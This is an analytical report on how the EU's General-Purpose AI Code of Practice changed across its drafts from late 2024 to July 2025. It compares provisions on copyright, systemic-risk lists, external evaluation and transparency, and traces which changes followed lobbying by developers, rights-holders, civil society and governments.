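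**Copyright.** The chairs clearly weakened the commitment on lawful access, from achieving a result to making an effort. They also softened a rule for companies that own search engines. In the first draft, if a website blocks an AI crawler, the company "will take appropriate measures" so that the block does not make the site harder to find in its search results (Sub-Measure 4.2). In the second draft, such companies are only "encouraged" to do so (Measure 2.6). Google and Microsoft, which both run search engines, stood to gain from this change.

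Other copyright provisions became firmer. The first draft encouraged signatories to accept complaints from rights-holders and to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it may reproduce protected works. The second draft turned both into commitments, though only larger companies had to accept complaints (Measures 2.9 and 2.11).

The chairs eased the publication provision by letting a company publish a model card or system card in place of the Model Report. Developers already tended to publish these documents, which describe a model's tests and limits, at release, so the leading companies could go on doing roughly what they did before. The chairs wrote that they had eased the provision by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but Measure 22 had already allowed that in almost the same words.

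### Whose requests the chairs met

The chairs added a short note to most of the safety provisions in the second draft, explaining what they had changed. In four of these notes, they attribute a concern to providers, and in each case they changed the text in response.

Providers had argued that there were few qualified external assessors, that strict mandates for external assessment could be onerous, and that the measure could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders had asked for mandatory testing before release. The chairs wrote the conditions in Measure 16.1 as a compromise between the two positions. Providers had also said that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond what the Act requires. A smaller change addressed their concern that there were no clear standards for estimating the computing power used in training.

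The fourth change gave signatories more time to send the AI Office their safety reports. Under the first draft, they would send reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before a model went on the market (Sub-Measure 20.3). Providers feared this implied that they needed approval. Under Measure 19.4 of the second draft, the report was due by the time of release, and the chairs only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. That largely removed the AI Office's chance to raise a problem before the public could use the model. The providers had a legal argument, because the Act gives the office no power to license models, but receiving reports early would not have given it a veto.

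Most of the other notes credit "respondents" or "stakeholders", who may or may not be developers. One such group persuaded the chairs to drop a requirement that a company send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. They had argued that the requirement would lead legal departments to insist on strict approval before staff could research risks. The copyright and transparency parts have no notes, so the draft itself does not show who asked for the weaker wording on lawful access.

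In the opening statement of the first draft, the chairs credited the "expertise and experience of Working Group members". In the second, they added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers. The change was partly in which sources they acknowledged, since the conclusion of the first draft had already mentioned existing best practices and the provider workshop.

A new seventh principle was more substantial. The chairs wrote that the code should recognise cases where providers achieve "equal or superior safety outcomes through alternative approaches that are less burdensome". They did not say who had proposed it. The principle gave a company a basis for arguing that its own method should count in place of the one in the code, although a principle is not a commitment and the provider has to demonstrate the outcome.

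The chairs eased the provisions that providers had singled out, but the numerical targets and a more specific cybersecurity requirement made the second draft more demanding than the first in several places. The chairs had left the level of cybersecurity open in November. In December, after requests for more concrete mitigations, they asked signatories to protect unreleased model weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", in line with the third level of a security scale from RAND, a US research institute (Commitment 12).

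### First reactions

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have published their own responses in these weeks, so the chairs' notes are the best record of what providers wanted. Business associations were more vocal. On 11 December, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce called the first draft "deeply flawed", warned that it could burden American companies disproportionately, and complained that it went beyond the Act. Two days earlier, the law firm Freshfields had similarly written in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the draft introduced new obligations. Some additions were unavoidable because Article 55 leaves much unspecified.

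Hugging Face runs the main platform for sharing open models. Its response to the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), published on 12 December, was more positive and called the draft an important step.

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members include Google and Meta, criticized the second draft on the day it came out. In *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), it accused the chairs of reviving ideas that EU legislators had rejected, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. The first complaint has some basis, since the Act does not require third-party assessment, but the chairs had just narrowed that commitment. The second is weak, because Article 56 of the Act says that indicators should reflect differences in company size. The association also warned that "developer adherence to the Code is seriously at risk" without major improvements,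 an early use of the leverage that companies had because the Code was voluntary.

Civil society groups mostly objected to the list of risks. In its December submission on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented, present harms to fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted the list to include large-scale violations of fundamental rights. The chairs put risks to fundamental rights in the second draft's additional tier, which fell well short of that request. In its comments on that draft, CAIDP repeated the demand and counted 30 uses of "are encouraged".

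The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. On 27 January 2025, sixteen associations of publishers, film producers, music companies and other rights-holders wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In their *Right holders' joint letter on the Second Draft Code of Practice* (2025), they accused the chairs of undercutting EU law by asking only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" on lawful access. A comparison of the two drafts supports them on this point.

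The associations' other objections are less convincing as evidence that the second draft weakened the first. They criticised the same phrase in the rules on datasets bought or obtained from others, but those rules are stricter in the second draft, which adds requirements such as checking random samples when a supplier's assurances are insufficient. They also objected to the preference for robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website, because it does not work for all rights-holders. That preference was already in the first draft, and the associations complained that the co-chairs had acknowledged their feedback but kept the preference anyway. They also suggested in the letter that small companies might escape the duty to have a copyright policy. The draft exempts small companies from handling complaints and from some of the documentation, but they still need a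 policy.

COMMUNIA viewed the same draft more favourably, calling it "better, but not there yet" in the title of its 5 February analysis, *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

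## The third draft, March 2025: what was softened and who had asked for it

While rights-holders attacked the second draft in an open letter, the largest developers made much of their case in papers, some marked confidential, for the governments of EU member states. Enough of these papers have since become public to compare what the companies requested in January and February 2025 with what the chairs changed in the third draft, published on 11 March.

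### The requests of January and February 2025

Meta made the broadest complaint. In a confidential paper quoted in an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the company called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Its chief lobbyist also said Meta would not sign without significant changes.

Google and Microsoft were more specific. The investigators saw papers that both companies had sent to member states, and Germany's public lobby register contains several more. Google's entry on the code, the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists six papers. Google sent the first to the economy ministry on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop, and a 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, when written comments on the second draft were due. According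 to the timetable in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs were to meet member-state representatives in the week of 27 January, so German officials had time to read Google's objections first. Microsoft sent the ministry a ten-page paper and a two-page one on 10 February, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

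The most informative document is the seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google sent to the German digital ministry on 25 February. It is a joint text from several model providers, none of them named, and it appeals directly to the chairs, the vice-chairs and the AI Office. The companies asked them to:

- take "large-scale discrimination" off the mandatory risk list, and label the second tier of risks clearly as voluntary;
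- make external assessment optional, and encourage it only when a model adds risk and the company also lacks the expertise to assess that risk itself;
- delete the rule on datasets obtained from others (Measure 2.3), and either delete the rule on lawful access (Measure 2.4) or turn it into an encouragement;
- delete several key performance indicators, including the one that compared a company's framework with those of similar providers (KPI 15.5);
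- remove publication duties that had no clear safety benefit.

The second draft required external assessors if either of two conditions applied, and the companies asked for the requirement to apply only if both did. The second condition was a lack of in-house expertise, which the developers of the most capable models have the most of, so under the companies' version they would almost never have needed external assessors, however dangerous the model.

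Google was blunter with politicians. On 17 February it sent members of the Bundestag a one-page paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which objected to mandatory risk assessments by outsiders at every step of development. That was an exaggeration, because Measure 16.1 required outside assessment only under certain conditions.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions down to small details. The joint paper supports that conclusion and largely explains how they did so. Microsoft's two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, does not mention discrimination, but it shares whole sentences with the joint paper, for example on trade secrets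 in technical documentation. Several companies had evidently agreed on a text, and each reused passages from it. Joint positions are ordinary in lobbying, but an official who received the same paragraph from two rivals might have mistaken it for two independent judgements.

Business groups beyond the model developers also lobbied on copyright. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it concerned the data collection that the models depend on. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit told the investigators that the industry had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

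Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show that it had complied before anyone had accused it. In the joint paper, the companies added that only courts should interpret copyright law, and that the code would turn the AI Office into a copyright regulator. Their best argument was that a company training on a publicly available dataset may find little information about where the contents came from and have nobody to ask.

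### What the chairs changed

The third draft has 18 commitments instead of 21. Two apply to all providers, and 16 apply only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. The chairs moved the detailed measures into separate documents. In the table, the third draft's safety wording comes from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The heading for optional risks and the copyright wording come from quotations by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

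| Provision | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" (five risks, including discrimination) | Four risks; discrimination is among "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Softer |
| External assessment before release | "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment", under either of two conditions | "independent external systemic risk assessments", "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Neutral |
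| Key performance indicators | More than 60, all preliminary | "The draft does not include KPIs" | Softer |
| Copyright: datasets obtained from others | "copyright due diligence" | "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Softer |
| Publication of safety documents | The Framework and "Model Reports or similar documents" | "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", "where necessary" | Softer |

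The third draft replaces the December conditions for external assessment, which concerned added risk and in-house expertise, with a single exemption for models that are safe enough. In practice the two versions would cover much the same models, although the new one sounds firmer because it makes testing the default. The effect of the exemption depends largely on how a company may establish that a model is safe enough.

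Unlike the second draft, the third has no notes in its list of commitments on whose concerns the chairs had addressed. The chairs wrote only that they had focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying, simplifying and adding essential details, and that the feedback had led to "substantial changes". Readers therefore have to compare a particular change with the lobby papers and the published submissions to find out who wanted it.

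### Discrimination and the other fundamental rights

The case for developer influence looks strongest on the risk list. Google and Microsoft asked the chairs to make discrimination an optional risk rather than a mandatory one, and the chairs did. Tech Policy Press reported that four risks remained mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

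However, the joint paper also contains the best evidence against this explanation. The companies wrote that the chairs had themselves suggested removing discrimination, in the open questions on the feedback form for the second draft. Everyone in the plenary received that form, so a false statement about it would have been easy to expose. If the statement is accurate, the chairs were already considering the removal before these papers reached any ministry, and the companies were supporting an option the chairs had offered. The source of the chairs' idea is unknown. A provider may have suggested it in an earlier workshop, but the chairs could also have thought of it themselves, since they had said in December that they preferred risks that someone had shown how to assess.

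The companies also asked for the second tier of the list to be clearly labelled as voluntary, a request that has received less attention. The December wording on that tier was inconsistent, so the chairs had to resolve it one way or the other, and they did so as the companies wanted, with the new heading "for potential consideration". This change is better evidence of influence than the one on discrimination, since there is no sign that the chairs had proposed it first.

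According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the chairs acknowledged in the draft that the optional risks were serious, but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules. This reasoning rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, outdated model can discriminate against job applicants just as a new one can, but it cannot give an expert much help with a nerve agent. On a strict reading, discrimination therefore does not belong on the list.

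The definition also supports the opposite reading. Under it, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm, including harm to fundamental rights. CDT also challenged the strict reading by citing research on a dialect spoken in the United States, which found that bias against the dialect's speakers grew as models became larger, even though the larger models understood the dialect better. If that pattern is general, some discrimination gets worse with capability, which is close to what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means.

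CDT also argued that existing laws would not fill the gap. The Act's rules for AI systems apply to particular uses, such as hiring software, and the company that sells such software may be unable to correct a bias in a model that somebody else trained. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made a similar point by comparing models to car engines. She said that regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of relying on separate certification of every vehicle that uses it, and that the code gives the same kind of assurance for models inside thousands of applications. In an open letter to Virkkunen, civil society organisations protested against leaving assessment solely to downstream companies, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe as a long-standing aim of big tech lobbying. The organisations also objected in the letter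 that measures against privacy violations and child sexual abuse material would be voluntary.

The comparison with engines works well for faults that a model's developer can find and fix. In their joint paper, the developers replied that discrimination depends heavily on how someone deploys a model and is therefore especially hard to measure in the model itself. Both sides are partly right. A test can show that a model rates identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name, but not how many people will miss out on a job as a result.

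On 8 April, Microsoft sent the German economy ministry its paper on the new draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, and asked for harmful manipulation to be taken off the mandatory list too. Its reasoning repeats, almost word for word, what the joint paper had said about discrimination: the risk is "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". Microsoft was consistent, since the argument applies to both risks, but the chairs had moved discrimination off the list and kept manipulation on it. This weakens the chairs' position, because the Act's definition alone cannot explain that choice.

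Politicians who had worked on the Act also objected. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" in a letter to Virkkunen. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), probably the same letter, calls it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to reinterpret and narrow a law that the legislators had agreed on. The signatories wanted the leading providers to be required to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They warned that Europe's economy and democracy could suffer deeply if a major provider adopted more extreme political positions or made foreign interference in elections easier.

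The chairs partly answered this in their preamble, where they stated that a gap in the code does not release a provider from its duty under the Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code therefore could not legally narrow the Act. But companies sign the code to have a recognised way of showing compliance, and the AI Office had not suggested that it would look for risks beyond those on the list.

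Under the third draft, a signatory has to consider an optional risk only if the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. The chairs took both conditions from the Act, but they left it to the company to judge first whether a risk met them.

CAIDP wrote that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". In December, CDT had asked for a broader entry on discrimination. Its submission on the first draft argued that the word "large-scale" might leave small minorities unprotected, and that "illegal" might encourage companies to test too narrowly. The chairs then removed the entry from the mandatory list.

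### The indicators and the publication duty

The chairs deleted every key performance indicator, the largest change in the draft by volume, and told participants not to expect any in the final code. Nobody is on record as having asked for them all to be removed. In the joint paper, the companies asked the chairs to delete a handful of indicators and reduce the frequency of others. Microsoft asked for the rest to be "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible", and criticised the targets for engineering hours, saying they would lock in current methods and discourage automated testing.

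This makes simplification a more convincing explanation here than for the risk list. The chairs had only months to produce a usable text, too little time to defend each number against hundreds of participants. They presented the deletion as an exchange, writing that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Under Commitment II.14, signatories regularly notify the AI Office of how they are implementing the code and offer clarifications on request, including in interviews.

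Reporting is a weaker check than an indicator if the company decides what counts as success. The chairs could have dropped the targets for hours and kept the simpler indicators, such as the 30-day limit for giving outside researchers access. Instead they removed both, which benefited developers.

The publication duty is closer to what the companies requested. Signatories now had to publish only information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks, and only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The companies had asked for a similar test, which would require publication only where it improved safety. The change also has an independent legal reason, since the Act does not require providers to publish their safety reports. But that reason applied equally in December, when the chairs eased the duty but kept it. After the second draft,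 CAIDP had asked for public risk assessments, but the chairs moved towards the providers' position instead.

### Copyright

The European Commission said that the copyright section contained the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the changes as a retreat. The chairs had previously asked for due diligence on third-party datasets, but now asked for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. They also asked for "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of a model producing copyright-infringing output.

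The phrase "reasonable efforts" is not clear evidence of the companies' influence on the rule on third-party datasets. In the joint paper, the companies asked for it in place of "best efforts" in a different rule, on the opt-outs by which rights-holders reserve their works from data mining. The chairs had also already used "reasonable and proportionate" in the second draft, in December, including in the rule on third-party datasets, so the standard of effort in that rule hardly changed. The task changed more. The second draft called for due diligence, which means checking whether a dataset is clean, and described how to do it, for instance by sampling. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to obtain information, which a company can meet by asking for it.

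The companies had wanted the dataset rule deleted and got only part of what they asked for, but copyright is still the clearest case of developer influence in this draft. The sixteen associations of rights-holders had asked for the opposite in January, in detail, and the chairs knew both positions. Simplifying the text did not require reducing what companies had to do, and the Act's definition of systemic risk has no bearing on copyright. Apart from lobbying, the only remaining explanation is the developers' practical argument that information on public datasets is often unavailable. That argument justifies an exception for public datasets, but not a lighter rule for datasets that a company buys under contract from a supplier it can question.

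Writers, for their part, complained that the burden of proof fell on them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said that AI companies had used authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Nina George, the council's honorary president, said that without a title-by-title list of the works used, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs. The third draft made such checks harder by weakening the commitments to publish information on how a company complies with opt-outs. Open Future, a nonprofit that works on digital commons, concluded that the draft did not cover many ways of collecting data, including downloading pirated books.

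The German book trade association, the Börsenverein (2025), argued that the chairs had prejudged several questions about AI training and copyright that courts had not yet settled. It said they had done so at authors' expense and should have named the questions as open. It added that this was also bad for AI companies, because a developer could follow the code fully, satisfy the AI Office and still lose a lawsuit brought by an author. The developers had raised the same problem when they said that the AI Office should not interpret copyright law.

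### Pressure from governments

Politicians as well as companies were pressing for a lighter code. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. The same month, the Trump administration issued an executive order threatening tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The Commission had begun its own campaign to improve competitiveness by cutting regulation, and had dropped a planned directive on liability for AI harms. Virkkunen promised in Paris that the code would not create "any extra burden".

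Political pressure alone could account for the general direction of the third draft, but it is hard to separate from lobbying. Meta and Google had criticised the code a week before Virkkunen made her promise, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the companies had fitted their message to the Commission's new priorities and used the US government to push it. Political pressure also explains specific wording poorly, because a politician who wants less burden on business has no particular reason to care which list discrimination is on. No public document shows the Commission or any government instructing the chairs to soften a provision.

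The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission an often-cited letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025), but it came too late to affect the third draft. The letter became public only at the end of April, seven weeks after the draft.

### What the developers did not get

Microsoft's paper of 8 April is useful mainly for showing which of the company's requests the chairs had not met. Microsoft welcomed several improvements, especially in the transparency section, but asked again for external assessment to be voluntary. It now wanted the chairs to encourage outside testing only if three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. Its legal argument was fair, because Recital 114 of the Act allows a provider to choose internal or external testing as appropriate, and the chairs were going beyond that.

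The chairs also crossed what the companies had called a red line. In the joint paper, the companies had refused to give outside evaluators white-box or grey-box access, meaning full or partial access to a model's inner workings. They wanted evaluators to work only through an API, an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, and cited the danger that someone would steal the model or its secrets. In April, Microsoft was still objecting to the draft's emphasis on deeper access. The companies had a point about security, but evaluators limited to an API may miss capabilities that a model's safeguards hide.

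On cybersecurity, the companies had asked the chairs to revise the whole commitment and delete the rules on storing model weights. The chairs kept the third level of the RAND security scale as a minimum and pointed to higher levels beyond it. Other provisions that Microsoft wanted removed or narrowed included:

- reports on "near-misses" as well as confirmed serious incidents;
- formal qualifications, such as a PhD, for members of a company's own evaluation teams;
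- tests in languages that the provider does not claim to support;
- an early assessment of a model's likely capabilities and risks, due four weeks after the provider first notified the AI Office of the model and therefore often before training was complete;
- documentation of how a model's architecture departs from the standard, which Microsoft had already criticised in February as a threat to trade secrets.

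The chairs kept at least some of the provisions on external assessors, even though removing them was among the developers' highest priorities and the developers had a reasonable legal argument for it. This suggests that the chairs were not simply following the developers' wishes.

The developers also disagreed among themselves. Hugging Face, which was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, welcomed the better guidance for small companies and a new appendix on regular updates to the code. But it still objected, as it had since the first draft, to the risks that the chairs kept on the mandatory list. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. On this question Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was closer to the civil society groups than to Google. It had the same access to the chairs as the larger developers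 but won no changes to the choice of risks.

Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and found the reporting too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025), an online forum for constitutional law, went further and argued that the draft exceeded the obligations in the Act and that the drafting process conflicted with European procedural law. Companies with a commercial interest were therefore not the only critics who thought the code was too demanding.

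Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank that generally favours markets, had the opposite worry. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, he warned that the influence of major US technology companies could turn the code into a meaningless document that merely legitimised what they already did. He also thought the role of external evaluations was still unclear. The draft gives him some support, since the whole duty to bring in an external evaluator before release depends on the phrase "sufficiently safe".

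## The last round, April to July 2025

The comment period for the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The chairs then had just over a month before the legal deadline of 2 May, but they didn't finish the Code until 10 July. The Commission published no further draft in between, and most participants first heard what had changed at an online closing plenary on 3 July.

### Why the code was late

The AI Office said it had postponed the code to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a notice from the academic publishers' association STM. An AI Office official gave a similar reason in Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025). The trade association CCIA Europe blamed the drafters, saying they had spent months on proposals outside the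 scope of the Act.

Bertuzzi's *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (2025) gives two other reasons. The Commission wanted to align the code with its forthcoming guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models, and to secure the major AI companies' support while under pressure from the US government. The official explanation omits the second reason, but the same AI Office official stressed to Kroet that it was important for companies to sign.

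Developers got much of the extra time. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, wrote that the chairs and the AI Office had worked for two months to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible", partly in workshops only for model providers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. The two were arguing that industry had no grounds to demand a pause in the Act, so they had a reason to stress how much industry had already received.

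### Washington, the member states and the calls for a pause

In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the code as drafted (Bertuzzi and Whitford 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). Accounts differ on what the US asked for. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes a demand to withdraw the code. According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the administration asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, or at least to fix the code's flaws. STM reports that the Mission acknowledged improvements and asked for more flexibility and better protection of trade secrets. These accounts are compatible if the administration preferred a pause and proposed the edits as a fallback.

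Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, noted that the Mission's letter echoed many of the US technology companies' own complaints, including that parts of the code had no basis in the Act. A change that satisfied the Mission would often have satisfied Microsoft too, so one cannot tell from the final text which of them the drafters were listening to. Unlike the companies, the government could threaten a trade dispute. The AI Office official told Kroet that American companies remained "very proactive" and had not pulled back since the change of administration, so they could keep negotiating over the wording while their government attacked the code as a whole.

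Spain and several other member states wanted a comprehensive revision before adoption. STM mentions this alongside the rights-holders' complaints and contrasts it with the US position, which suggests that these governments wanted stronger protection for authors. By early July, several other governments had joined Google, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML in calling for a delay to the Act, partly because the code was still missing, according to Claims Journal's *EU* (2025).

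Two open letters increased the pressure just before the code was published. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors called the code "incomplete" and said companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz are mainly users of AI, so the campaign extended beyond AI developers, though Mistral had a direct stake in the code. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said publicly three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

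The founders had a fair point about timing, since the duties would apply within five weeks and the guidance on them was unpublished. But the duties had been public since 2024. Civil society groups replied in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry was using late technical standards to argue for delay when it was mainly responsible for their lateness. It is harder to hold industry mainly responsible for the code's lateness if all sides really had asked for longer consultations.

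The Commission refused some developers' request to postpone the duties, which took effect on 2 August. Its spokesperson said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, in remarks quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Developers still got something like a grace period to adjust, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year and had promised signatories lenient treatment in the meantime.

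### Who saw the text in June

The most serious allegation about this period came on 30 June, when Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They named no witness and cited no document. Nemitz had retired that year as a director at the Commission, so he may well have had inside knowledge. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted a stricter code.

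Other reporting supports the central part of the claim. On 10 June, Bertuzzi reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (2025) that the Commission was engaging leading AI companies to secure their support, although they had not yet seen the parts on copyright. Two weeks later, he reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (2025) that companies developing general-purpose models had received a streamlined draft of the safety rules. Members of the European Parliament then complained in a letter, quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes while "most providers reportedly received the full text".

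The details are less certain. Bertuzzi did not report that only US companies had early access, and Mistral may have had it too. The members of Parliament got their information about the full text second-hand. Caroli and Uuk confirm the provider-only workshops, but the claim that companies also had individual meetings in these weeks comes from Nemitz and Oueslati. It is plausible, since Google had met the Commission privately in January.

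The Commission's known defence is that everyone could engage "through the same channels". It said this at the beginning of May, so the statement cannot have been a response to the complaint about a draft that circulated in June. When the code came out, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", which does not address the complaint either.

Early access matters because a company that has the wording can object to particular clauses, which is not possible for someone who sees only a summary a week before publication. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct loss of transparency from about the time of the third draft. The experts had not had this complaint at the start.

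Still, the June draft did not give developers everything they wanted. According to Bertuzzi, it extended the risk categories to fundamental rights and democratic processes and kept third-party evaluators. Developers had opposed both in their papers, and although they saw these provisions before anyone else, they did not get them removed.

### Signatures as leverage

Nemitz and Oueslati also explained why the Commission might have granted such access. They wrote that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", so a company could extract concessions by threatening not to sign. Bertuzzi's account of the delay supports this, as does Haeck's description of the Commission's task, which was to produce something that met its own aims and was palatable to the companies and the Trump administration.

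The Commission did have alternatives to a code the companies would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that it could adopt the code without their signatures, perhaps in a stricter version. It could also have written common rules under Article 56, which would have bound every company. The Act says only that the Commission may do this, so Nemitz and Oueslati overstated the point when they wrote that it "will have to" propose such rules if companies stayed away.

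In practice this threat was weak in the summer of 2025, because the developers could reasonably doubt that the Commission would carry it out. To write common rules, the Commission would have had to put a text to a committee of member states, some of which were asking for a delay. It would also have had to impose binding rules while the US government was objecting even to voluntary ones.

The companies' threat not to sign also had limits, since refusing did not release a company from its legal duties. Nemitz and Oueslati added that US courts might treat a refusal as negligence and award punitive damages, but they cited no case, and the claim is speculative. Meta still refused to sign after the chairs had softened the text twice, so concessions did not reliably persuade companies to sign.

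### What changed between March and July

The final safety wording below comes from the published safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Provision | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Four mandatory risks; others "for potential consideration" | The same four; signatories "will identify" further systemic risks through a set process | Firmer |
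| External assessment before release | "independent external systemic risk assessments", "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Independent external evaluators take part in model evaluations, unless one of two conditions applies | Mixed |
| Measurable indicators | None; "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead | None; records of implementation available to the AI Office "upon request" | Softer |
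| Copyright: datasets obtained from others | "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure | Softer |
| Publication of safety documents | "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", "where necessary" | "a summarised version of their Framework and Model Report(s)", "insofar as necessary" | Neutral |

**External assessment.** The chairs again refused to make external testing voluntary. They also replaced the vague phrase "sufficiently safe" with a definition. A company can skip external evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This means that the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that it has no known differences likely to increase the risk. A company's most capable model to date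 would rarely meet these conditions.

The evaluators' role narrowed, though. The third draft committed signatories to external assessments of systemic risk, while under the final text external evaluators help test the model and the company decides what the results mean for the risk and whether to release the model.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may provide this access through an API, as the developers had wanted. This looks like a workable compromise, because companies don't have to hand over the model itself and evaluators can still look for capabilities that safeguards would hide.

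**Indicators.** In March, the chairs had offered regular reporting in exchange for dropping the indicators. The final chapter does not include regular reporting as a general commitment. Companies still send the AI Office their Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports, but they have to provide other evidence of how they follow the code only when the office asks. The developers therefore avoided the indicators and much of the reporting that was meant to replace them.

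**Copyright.** The rule on datasets obtained from others, which the chairs had already weakened in March, was removed in July. Marcelin and Apraxine count five copyright measures in the final text, one fewer than in the third draft, and Torchio and Goodger criticise the remaining rules on data collection for covering only web crawling. The code does not commit a company that buys a dataset to asking how the supplier obtained the works in it. EU copyright law still applies to that company, but the code no longer helps rights-holders find out how their works were obtained.

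Other copyright rules became stricter. Gilbert + Tobin note that signatories must now comply with widely used machine-readable opt-outs, where the third draft, from March, required only "best efforts". They must also put technical safeguards in place against output that reproduces protected training content, where the third draft required reasonable efforts to reduce that risk. The third draft exempted developers of open-source models from the rule on acceptable use, but they must now warn users in the documentation against infringing uses. But the duty to keep crawlers away from pirate sites became narrower and now covers only sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent and repeated infringers.

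The July text deleted the dataset rule, as the developers had asked in February, but it did not weaken every copyright commitment.

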